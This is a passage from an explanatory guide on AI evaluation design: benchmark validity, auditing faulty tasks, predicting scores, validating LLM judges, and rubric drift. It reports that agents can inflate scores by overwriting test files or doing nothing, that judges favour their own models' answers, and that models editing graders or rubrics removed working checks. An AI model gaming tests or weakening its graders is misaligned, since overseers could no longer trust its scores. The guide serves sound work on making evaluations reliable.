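Model scores provide a second way to check the labels, because benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the 48 benchmarks that had usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed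 much better, but agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was often as high as agreement within each group.

BBQ, a popular test of social bias, is one of the clearest cases. An item might mention that Maria and John go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Someone who sees BBQ listed under "bias" in an evaluation plan could therefore think the plan covers bias, even though BBQ scores may partly reflect reasoning ability.

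In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an LLM judge, was about twice as strong a predictor of similar rankings as a shared concept. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that any of them is badly made, since "safety" can reasonably mean several things. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, the shop's employee needs to see one or two real items and how the benchmark scores them to tell whether it fits.

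The same study also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. Similarly, testing only invalid refund requests will favour a model that is too strict, and testing only valid ones will favour a model that is too generous.

### A coverage table for the shop

The pipeline can show gaps in a plan with a table that has the parts of the evaluation objective in rows and the benchmarks in columns. It marks each cell as a direct measure, a related measure or neither, following the Network's distinction. A related measure could test the same job in another language or trade.

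| Part of the objective | tau-bench, retail tasks (English) | Ticket-Bench (Spanish part) | La Leaderboard (Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes orders correctly in English | Direct | Related: ticket purchases in Spanish | Nothing |
| Changes orders correctly in Spanish | Related: same job in English | Related: football tickets | Related: general comprehension |
| Refuses changes that the policy forbids | Direct, but English only and about seven tasks | Nothing | Nothing |
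| Explains the returns policy clearly | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Calms angry customers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the figure of seven tasks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They found that 6% of tau-bench's retail tasks are deliberately impossible, so the model should refuse the customer's request. These tasks are too few to usefully estimate how often a model grants a request it should refuse.

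The second row has three related measures but no direct one, and a model could pass all three and still fail at Spanish order changes. For example, neither an English test nor a Spanish comprehension test would reveal the trouble with English tool arguments that Yano and colleagues encountered in Japanese.

Only the first row is fully covered, so the pipeline can skip it and ask about the rest:

1. No benchmark tests order changes in Spanish. Can you supply past cases, or should football tickets serve as a rough guide?
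2. Only about seven tasks test whether a model refuses forbidden changes, all in English. Do you need more?
3. Nothing tests explanations of the returns policy. Will the release decision depend on them?
4. Does "support" include calming angry customers?

These questions take less time to answer than a full plan takes to read.

One of the table's two weak points is its marks. A language model can draft them, but if it wrongly marks Ticket-Bench as a direct measure of Spanish order changes, the most important question is lost. The employee should see a sample item behind every "direct" mark, which here means reading one or two tau-bench conversations.

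The rows are the other weak point. If nobody lists "refuses changes that the policy forbids" as part of the objective, the table will not show it as a gap. The employee, or preferably someone from the support team, should confirm the rows before the pipeline searches for benchmarks. The pipeline can then fill in the columns and return its questions.

### Faulty items that reviewers missed

A benchmark that suits the objective can still contain items that no model can pass, or that any model can pass. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard to find such faults in benchmarks where a program can check what an agent produces. Each task in these benchmarks has four parts: the instruction to the agent, a reference solution, a grading script, and the environment of files and software the agent works with.

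Each part may look fine alone and still conflict with the others, so BenchGuard gives all four parts to a language model in one prompt. The model first works out what the instruction asks for. It then checks whether the reference solution produces that result, whether the script grades it, whether the instruction omits or contradicts anything important, and whether the necessary files and software are there. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding comes with its evidence, a severity level and a confidence score. Some simpler checks run as ordinary code.

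The team tried this on ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data analysis tasks from several sciences. Its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds. The audit still found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instruction told the agent to analyse a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the instruction asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would have failed.

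Tu and colleagues suggest that authors miss such faults because they know their own solution too well. Once they have written a program that reads a particular file, that choice seems obvious, and they no longer notice that the instruction points to a different one. More reviewers may not help much if they also start from the reference solution.

The 12 defects don't show how many faults BenchGuard misses, because the audit itself found them. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test because experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, fixing 24 issues. BenchGuard identified 20 of these issues (83.3%) by pooling the findings of five models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%), and the other models noticed different things and added seven more. Stronger models are available now, and one of them alone might do better.

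The whole audit cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor complaints. The team sorted through the 272 that did not match an expert revision. Of these, 24 looked like strong candidates, and they covered five separate problems. The sorting took just under an hour, so the expert's time probably cost more than the audit.

That hour is hard to avoid, because many findings depend on scientific judgment. In one BIXBench task, the instruction asked for all genes with a significant difference, but the reference solution dropped two samples, which the instruction did not mention. All five models flagged this, and the earlier expert review had not. If the author had a good reason to exclude the samples, the instruction should mention it. Otherwise, the reference solution is wrong. A biologist has to decide, because the files do not show whether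 there was a good reason. BenchGuard's confidence scores can help sort the findings, but Tu and colleagues warn that they are not reliable probabilities.

BenchGuard does not cover open-ended conversations and leaves interactive tool use for future work. The shop therefore can't assume that BenchGuard would find 83% of the faults in a support benchmark. The same kind of cross-check should still be useful, for example to compare the refund in the answer key with the refund the written policy allows.

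### High scores for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use tests of agents. It separates two kinds of validity. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader passes the agent if and only if it completed the task. When the team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

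These were the largest scoring errors:

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that lists the whole database passes impossible tasks and some text searches | Such an agent scores 40% |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An impossible task counts as solved if the database stays unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
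| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | One leading agent scores 28 points too low |

The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld measure distortions in the scores of real systems, while those for SWE-Lancer and tau-bench show what a useless or dishonest agent could score. A good model that correctly refuses an impossible flight change deserves its point, so its tau-bench score is not necessarily 38 points too high. But a low tau-bench score is hard to interpret, because in the team's comparison the agent that did nothing beat a GPT-4o agent that had solved 35% of the airline tasks.

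The retail tasks, which the shop would use, are much less exposed. By the same counts, an agent that did nothing would score about 6% on them, and one that listed the database would score about 10%. An employee choosing between "airline" and "retail" in a plan would have no reason to consider this difference. The faults may have changed since 2025 as maintainers updated the benchmarks, which is a reason to test the current version instead of relying on an old audit.

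Two of the checklist's ideas lead to very cheap tests that don't require anyone to read the items. The pipeline can run an agent that does nothing and check that it scores close to zero. It can also run a scripted solution known to be right and check that it passes every task. If the do-nothing agent scores 38% or the scripted solution fails a task, something is wrong with the tasks or the grader, and the pipeline can stop before it spends money on hundreds of conversations.

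Faulty items are common enough to affect comparisons between models. In a larger audit of 168 benchmarks, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used agents to flag problematic tasks. Removing those tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Expert reviews and independent reports supported the flags, which is stronger evidence that the tasks were faulty than the higher scores, because removing any set of hard tasks raises scores.

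These audits suggest that software should check the items first and a person should review only the ones it flags. Even careful experts missed faults in the tedious work of comparing four files for each of 50 tasks, which a group of models does in minutes. The reviewer should know the subject, so a science benchmark needs a scientist and the shop's refund tasks need someone who handles refunds.

### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

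A plan with good coverage and sound items still has to fit the budget. One way to save money is to predict scores from existing results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* distinguishes two versions of this: asking a model fewer questions from each benchmark, and predicting its scores on benchmarks it has not been tested on.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested the second version. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest. For model $m$ and benchmark $b$, the prediction is

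$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_m \cdot v_b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known scores, $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average, and $\bar{x}_b$ is the benchmark's average. The last term is a correction for this kind of model on this kind of benchmark, based on two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark. Suppose the overall average is 60, the model usually scores 10 points above average, the benchmark is 15 points harder than average, and the correction is 3. The prediction is 60 + 10 − 15 + 3, or 58. The actual calculation first stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together.

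This works because scores on different benchmarks are closely related. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The first was roughly general ability, and the second separated groups of subjects.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. When they measured a model on five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error over its full set of public scores was 3.93 points, or 4.55 with five cheaper benchmarks. These two figures somewhat understate the error, because the team chose the benchmarks using the same table of scores and counted each measured score as a prediction with no error. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with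 five.

The method runs no new tests on most of the benchmarks. Its predicted scores also put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the true gap was at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs, including near-ties.

Some errors are much larger than the median, though. The range that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide. If BenchPress predicted 76% for model B on a Spanish test, the true score could easily be 65% or 85%. The shop would release a model at 85% and perhaps not at 65%. Under equal weights, B led A by only two points, well below the typical error.

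Predictions are least reliable for models that resemble no other model in the table, and for benchmarks with few known scores or no similar benchmark. The benchmarks hardest to predict from a single other benchmark included a safety test and ComplexFuncBench, a test of tool use. Even the best single predictor of ComplexFuncBench, tau-bench's airline tasks, had a median error of more than 11 points. A support assistant needs these kinds of tests. Results on cases the shop writes itself would be harder still to predict, because no other model has a score on them.

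If two factors explain almost everything, any decent benchmark may rank the models in much the same way, and public scores and predictions would probably be enough to shorten a list of 20 models to three. The shop still needs the coverage table because it also wants to know whether the best model is good enough, which depends on that model's actual success rate. The two factors also describe the benchmarks that people already run and report, and few of those are likely to involve refusing refunds in Spanish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails.

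Their cheaper set of five benchmarks shows how saving money can make a plan less suited to its purpose. The set covers science, general knowledge, programming and mathematics with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. It is sensible for estimating a model's overall profile, but if the shop used it as its plan, almost every row of the coverage table would be empty.

A model's benchmark score can also be predicted from its answers to a subset of the questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of doing this on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of items and fitting a regression to predict the others beat most of the more elaborate selection methods. All the methods depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than those in the training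 data. For a team testing recent models, a random sample is therefore a better default than a selection based on earlier models.

### Which cuts need approval

Running all 228 tasks twice would put the shop $52 over its $2,000 budget. The pipeline could remove four random tasks in each language without anyone's approval, because using 220 tasks increases the margin of error for a score of 77% by only about a tenth of a point. This would lower the cost to $1,980, and the remaining $20 would pay for a small trial run. The report should give the number of tasks used.

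The pipeline could also drop Spanish and run three trials of the English tasks for $1,539. This plan looks better on cost and number of trials, which software can easily calculate, but it leaves out half of the question.

The coverage table can help the pipeline distinguish these two cases. If a cut leaves every mark in the table unchanged and only makes the scores slightly less precise, the pipeline can make the cut and report it. If a cut turns a "direct" into a "related" or a "nothing", or leaves a row with only a handful of tasks, a person should confirm it first. The table below applies this to the shop.

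| Cut | Saving | What the shop loses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove eight random tasks, four per language | $72 over two trials | Almost no precision | Software, with a note in the report |
| Stop testing a model that is far behind after 40 tasks | $282 per trial | An exact score for a model it will not use | Software, under a rule agreed beforehand |
| Skip a general knowledge test and use a predicted score | The cost of that test | A measured score that was only background | Software, with a label that says "predicted" |
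| Run one trial instead of two | About $990 | Evidence of whether a model succeeds repeatedly | A person |
| Use football tickets in place of Spanish order changes | The work of writing new cases | The only direct test in Spanish | A person |
| Drop Spanish | $513 per trial | Half of the objective | A person |

The second cut needs an agreed rule because early results are noisy. If model C has solved 16 of the first 40 tasks and model B has solved 31, the gap is about 37 points with a margin of error of about 20, so C is very unlikely to catch up. A gap of 10 points would be too small to justify stopping that early. The tasks also have to come in random order, because otherwise C might have had the harder ones first.

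A series of small cuts can also add up to a large one. To run three trials in both languages within budget, the pipeline would have to reduce the tasks from 114 to 74 per language. The margin of error for a Spanish score of 76% would then grow from about eight points to about ten. All the marks in the table would stay the same, but the shop might no longer be able to tell whether a model meets its standard. The employee can address this by specifying in advance the smallest difference that would change their decision. The pipeline then prompts the employee only when a cut would make that difference undetectable.

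Deleting faulty items is also a cut, so the same rule should apply. An audit of tau-bench might flag the seven impossible retail tasks, because an agent that does nothing passes them. If the pipeline deletes them, the remaining tasks are sounder, but the plan no longer tests whether a model refuses forbidden changes. A better repair is to keep the tasks and require the model to tell the customer that the change is not allowed. The software can find the fault and propose both repairs, but someone at the shop should choose between them.

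## Comparisons with human labels: how far grading can be automated

If the shop keeps the tasks with forbidden changes, a person or a program has to read the replies to see whether the model refused. An LLM judge can read hundreds of them in minutes, but official guidance recommends checking its grades against human labels. The shop still has to decide how many labels to collect and how to use them.

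### What an agreement figure can hide

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same grade. If a support worker accepts 90 of 100 replies, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the worker 90% of the time but catches none of the ten replies the worker rejected.

Researchers often use a measure that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

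$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement, and $D_e$ is the rate expected if the same grades were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that accepts everything scores about 0.

A judge that is far too strict can also have high accuracy if most of the answers in the test set are flawed. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying et al., 2026) describes a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 52% on a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, but 89% on a set where nine in ten are flawed. Sets with mostly flawed answers are common because teams often build test sets for judges by planting errors. It is safer to report separately the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad answers that fail.

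A high average can also hide poor agreement on some kinds of reply. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of English replies and 70% of Spanish ones, and four in five replies are in English, its overall agreement is 90%. The shop would trust the judge and get unreliable grades in Spanish, the language the shop knows least about. It should check the judge separately on Spanish replies and on forbidden refunds, even if that means labelling more of those replies than a random sample would contain.

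A good rate of agreement with human labels is hard to define. Two experienced support workers will disagree about some replies, so even a careful person would not match the majority every time. Agreement of 80% could be excellent for grading politeness but terrible for grading whether a refund was allowed.

### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

One way around this problem is to compare the judge with a person doing the same job. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

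Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and the judge each grade the same 100 replies. The evaluator first compares the judge with Ana by checking, for each reply, whose grade is closer to Ben's and Carla's, and a tie counts for both. If the judge does at least as well as Ana on 85 replies, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 90, the judge is five percentage points behind.

The test allows the judge to trail by a margin, because a judge is much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The judge counts as beating Ana if there is statistically significant evidence that it trails her by less than the margin. The evaluator repeats this for Ben and Carla, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the people. With a 20-point margin, a judge can pass and still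 be noticeably worse than the experts it replaces, so a team grading refunds may want a smaller margin.

In 2025, with models such as GPT-4o, nine of ten datasets had at least one judge that passed under some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where raters compare two conversations with chatbots, a task close to what the shop wants. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

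Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, give a more recent picture. Their version of the test works even if different people labelled different items. It measures the agreement among three human labels per item, $R_h$, then swaps one of the three for the judge's label and measures the agreement again, $R_m$. The judge passes if

$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

holds in at least 95% of random resamples of the data. If the people's agreement is 0.60, for example, the judge may lower it to just above 0.56.

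Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. The second figure is a little too high, because some of the best prompts probably did best by chance. But 11 of the 18 models were small and open-weight, which lowered both figures. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Newer models may do better.

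The task mattered more than the choice of judge or prompt. With the standard prompt, every judge passed the test on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on persuasiveness or on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness dataset (0.90), but the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61. Judges can therefore fail even where people agree with each other, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

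One dataset had known right answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test has two weaknesses that matter to the shop. It compares the judge with the whole pool of raters, so it can miss a problem with one group. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but three of them failed when compared with Latinx raters alone. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. If tired support workers and the judge both accept a friendly reply that gives the wrong number of days for returns, the test will count this as agreement. A mechanical check against the written policy would catch the error.

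### Sending uncertain cases to someone else

A judge that is unreliable on average may still be reliable when it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use this to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people:

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge is confident}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of disagreement that the evaluator will tolerate (it has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha).

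The method first needs a usable measure of confidence. The probabilities GPT-4 Turbo gave for its own choices overstated its agreement with people, with an average error of about 22 percentage points on one dataset. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model a few labels from one person and had it grade as that person might, then repeated this for up to five people and averaged the results. This cut the error to under 10 points.

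The evaluator then uses a set of human labels to find the cutoff. They start with only the most confident cases and admit less confident ones as long as a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate stays below the target. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases above the cutoff, the observed rate is 6% and the upper estimate is about 9%, which would meet a target of 10%. With 15 disagreements, the upper estimate would be slightly over 10%, and the evaluator would have to stop at a stricter cutoff.

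On comparisons of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and passed each case from a cheap model to stronger ones until one was confident enough to judge it. The models judged 63.2% of the cases this way and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% the method was designed to achieve. These models are old, but the method's guarantee does not depend on which model is the judge, and a better judge could judge more of the cases.

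In the paper, the cases that no model could grade confidently stayed ungraded. People also agreed less about these cases, so they were probably harder. If the shop's pipeline dropped them, its scores would be based on the easier conversations. The shop could send them to a support worker instead, though Jung and colleagues did not test this.

The main tests used about 500 human labels to set the cutoff. The shop has only 684 conversations in a single trial of three models, so it might as well have people grade all of them. The method makes more sense for a company that grades thousands of similar conversations every month. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all confident cases, so the remaining errors could be concentrated in the Spanish conversations.

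### Correcting the score

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only what share of answers is acceptable, not whether each grade is right. In that case, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) can use a small set of human labels to correct the average of a large set of machine grades.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80%. People also label a random sample of 200. On this sample, the judge passes 78% and people pass 70%, so the judge is eight points too generous. Subtracting this from the judge's overall figure gives the corrected estimate:

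$$80\% - (78\% - 70\%) = 72\%$$

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Say that only the judge passes 10% of the sampled answers and only people pass 2%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.02 - 0.08^2}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The first term comes from estimating the judge's bias on only 200 answers, and the second from having a limited number of machine grades. With the human labels alone, the estimate would be 70% and the standard error $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200}$, or about 3.2 points. People would have to label about 360 answers to reach a standard error of 2.4 points without the judge.

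The uncorrected 80% falls outside the corrected estimate's 95% range of roughly 67% to 77%, even though its margin of error of less than one point makes it look by far the most precise of the three figures. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 human labels, so grading another 100,000 answers automatically would make the 80% look even more precise but hardly improve the corrected estimate.

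A judge that often disagrees with people can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. If 20% of the answers were passed by the judge but not by people, and 12% by people but not by the judge, the bias would still be eight points, but the standard error would rise to 4.0 points. The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge or to use a version of the method that gives the judge's grades less weight.

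The sample also has to be random. People often label the answers that look suspicious, which helps them find errors but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common errors are. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right, so if people label carelessly, the estimate will be wrong even when its margin of error is small.

The gain is smaller for an evaluation the size of the shop's. If people labelled 60 of one model's 228 conversations and disagreed with the judge at the rates in the first example, the standard error would be about five points instead of six. The shop would still learn how generous the judge is, which could matter more than the extra precision. It would need a separate sample of labels for each model, because a judge can be more generous to one than to another.

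### Rubrics that people change after seeing the answers

All three methods assume that people know what they are looking for. Someone has to write that down as a rubric, and a bad rubric can do more damage than a weak judge.

Asgari and colleagues showed this with reports on security problems in invented cloud computing systems. They knew which reports were correct because they had planted the flaws. The judge passed 96% of the correct reports when it used a rubric of six checks written by hand, but only 4% when it used 12 checks written by a model. It caught every flaw with either rubric, and the results differed by only a few points across the three Claude models used as the judge.

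The model's checks required things that the task did not require, such as advice on fixing a problem. A report had to pass every check, so even a low error rate in each check added up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good reports will pass all ten.

The handwritten rubric had an advantage because its author knew which flaws were in the reports. But a similar problem appeared with answers that outside annotators had labelled for faithfulness to a source. The judge passed 81% of the faithful answers when it gave only an overall verdict, but 41% when it used ten general checks written by a model. Judging without a rubric also failed in the security task. The default judge had no instruction to check for completeness, so it passed every report that had missed a problem.

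Some judges' verdicts also depend too little on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor, although the researchers checked them by hand. The newer Claude models in the security study clearly responded to the rubric. A team can test whether its own judge does so by reversing a few criteria and grading the same replies again.

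The shop's employee could prevent some of these problems by approving the rubric, but people often do not know what they want until they see some answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model whose task was to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants gave answers a thumbs up or down, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their grades.

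Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not expected, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two people at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another had ruled out hashtags and then came across answers that listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One person who had started by choosing criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

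The study had only nine participants, all experienced developers. They had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and the answers came from GPT-3.5. Shankar and colleagues did not measure how much the changes would have altered a model's score. They suspect that criteria never fully settle because people keep adapting them to the model's output, but the sessions were too short to test this.

Later work has mostly built on the idea. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites it as a precedent for deriving criteria from answers, and checks rubrics by measuring how often they wrongly pass or fail an answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes software that compares pairs of answers and adds criteria, such as evidence and practicality, to rubrics written by people. This suggests that answers contain useful information a rubric's first author lacked, but it does not show how often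 people change their minds.

Shankar and colleagues also ran a small test comparing EvalGen, using human-approved criteria, with a fully automatic tool on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen needed four checks instead of nine and caught 73% of the bad outputs instead of 49%, while both tools wrongly failed good outputs equally often. For medical transcripts, EvalGen needed three checks instead of five, and both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and the two tools selected checks differently, so the better result may not be entirely due to human input.

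This is a good reason for the shop's employee to approve the rubric after a small trial run instead of along with the benchmark plan. The employee could first grade about 20 replies from the trial, then edit the rubric and approve it before the full run. Hiding the models' names during the trial would make it hard to favour one of them, which addresses the apparent conflict with the advice to fix the methods before seeing any results. If the employee still wants to change the rubric after the full run, the pipeline can regrade the stored replies of all three models and report both sets of scores.

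### Checking software that reads logs

Judges can also scan logs to find out why a model failed or whether a test was fair. Their accuracy depends heavily on what they scan for.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two models to look for faulty tasks among the 50 airline tasks of tau-bench. The models received the conversation, company policy and answer key for a failed run, and had to decide whether the agent or the benchmark caused the failure. The researchers checked the tasks by hand and found 25 faulty. A team at Amazon had independently reviewed the same benchmark.

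| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision: share of flags that were right | Recall: share of faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's human reviewers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed fewer faults than the second human team but raised more false alarms. This makes them suitable for a first pass, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't examine a problem that nobody flagged. The models' measured recall may be somewhat too high, though, because Kirgis and colleagues started their manual check from initial automatic results, which could have drawn their attention to the same faults. The two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so the human labels used as the reference are also uncertain.

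After the researchers reviewed the tasks and removed the faulty ones, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also used a scanner to find conversations in which a customer talked the agent into breaking company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A shop would want to know this before letting a model issue refunds.

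Scanners do much better with behaviour that is easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues built one to detect when a model refuses a cybersecurity task. On 400 labelled samples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1.

Even in this case, the researchers changed the definition after looking at the results. They noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and decided to count this as an indirect refusal. This is much like the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. The team then checked the revised scanner against the same validation set, whereas Kirgis and colleagues recommend using logs that were not used to refine the rubric.

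Dubois and colleagues give several other rules for validation. The sample should include passes and failures, uncertain cases, and every category in the rubric. The people labelling it should not see the scanner's answers. For subjective qualities such as tone, several people should label each item. Anyone who changes the scanner's model should validate the scanner again, since a new model may apply the same rubric differently.

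They also recommend reading some of the logs that the scanner did not flag, a step that is easy to skip. Suppose a scanner flags 20 of the shop's 684 conversations as containing improper refunds, and a support worker confirms 19. If 3% of the other 664 also contain one, the scanner has missed about 20 and found fewer than half, even though nearly all its flags were correct. Reading 100 unflagged conversations would probably turn up about three of the missed refunds, enough to reveal the problem.

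### Models that grade themselves

Model judges sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models. Dubois and colleagues advise measuring this bias on the data at hand, because its size varies between datasets. A judge may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because they really are better, and human labels can separate the two explanations.

Suppose the judge comes from the same developer as model A. It passes 82% of A's replies and 78% of B's, while people pass 74% of A's and 76% of B's on the same conversations. The judge's pass rate is therefore eight points too high for A and two points too high for B, and correcting for this turns A's four-point lead into a two-point deficit. With 200 human labels per model, a two-point difference would still be too small to trust, so the shop could say that the human labels don't support A's lead, but not that B is better.

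Using a judge model from a developer with no model in the comparison is an easy precaution. It helps less than having a person check, because different models can make the same mistakes. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

A model can also influence its own score by working on the evaluation itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports on tests of the model before release, discloses that the company used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. The scores may still be right. A model that repairs a grader might make it more accurate, but it might also remove a strict check that it mistakes for a bug, and the evaluation would look normal either way.

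Asgari and colleagues found a related problem in experiments where Claude models reviewed rubrics for gaps and ambiguity without seeing any human labels. After several rounds of review, the share of correct security reports that passed under the handwritten rubric fell from 97% to 6%, because the reviewer kept adding its own requirements. The reviewer also deleted a check for missing problems from another rubric, which human labels had helped to shape, on the grounds that the check was vague. The share of unexpected omissions that this rubric caught then fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

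To find out which checks were useful, the researchers divided the credit for each caught flaw equally among the checks that marked the report as failing. They also recorded cases where only one check caught the flaw. The models mostly deleted checks that worked. Of the 186 deleted checks, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report.

The best protection tested combined several rules. The software froze any check that came from human labels, screened each revision for its effect on labelled reports, and rejected changes that removed useful checks or added harmful ones. Using only 36 labelled reports to make these decisions, it kept nine of ten deteriorating rubrics within five points of their original quality.

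The shop could apply the same idea whenever a model changes the shop's grader. The employee would label a few dozen replies once, including some in Spanish and some with forbidden refunds, and the pipeline would store them where the model can't edit them. After each change, the pipeline would regrade these replies and stop if any grade moved away from the employee's.

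## Studies of reported results: how reporting choices change the conclusion

Even when every grade is correct, the reported result depends on how the pipeline summarizes the grades. Suppose a model gets an order change right 90% of the time, independently on each try, and the pipeline tries every task five times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and the chance of five successes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An evaluator could truthfully report that the model can do practically every task, that it is 90% accurate, or that it fails at least once on about two tasks in five.

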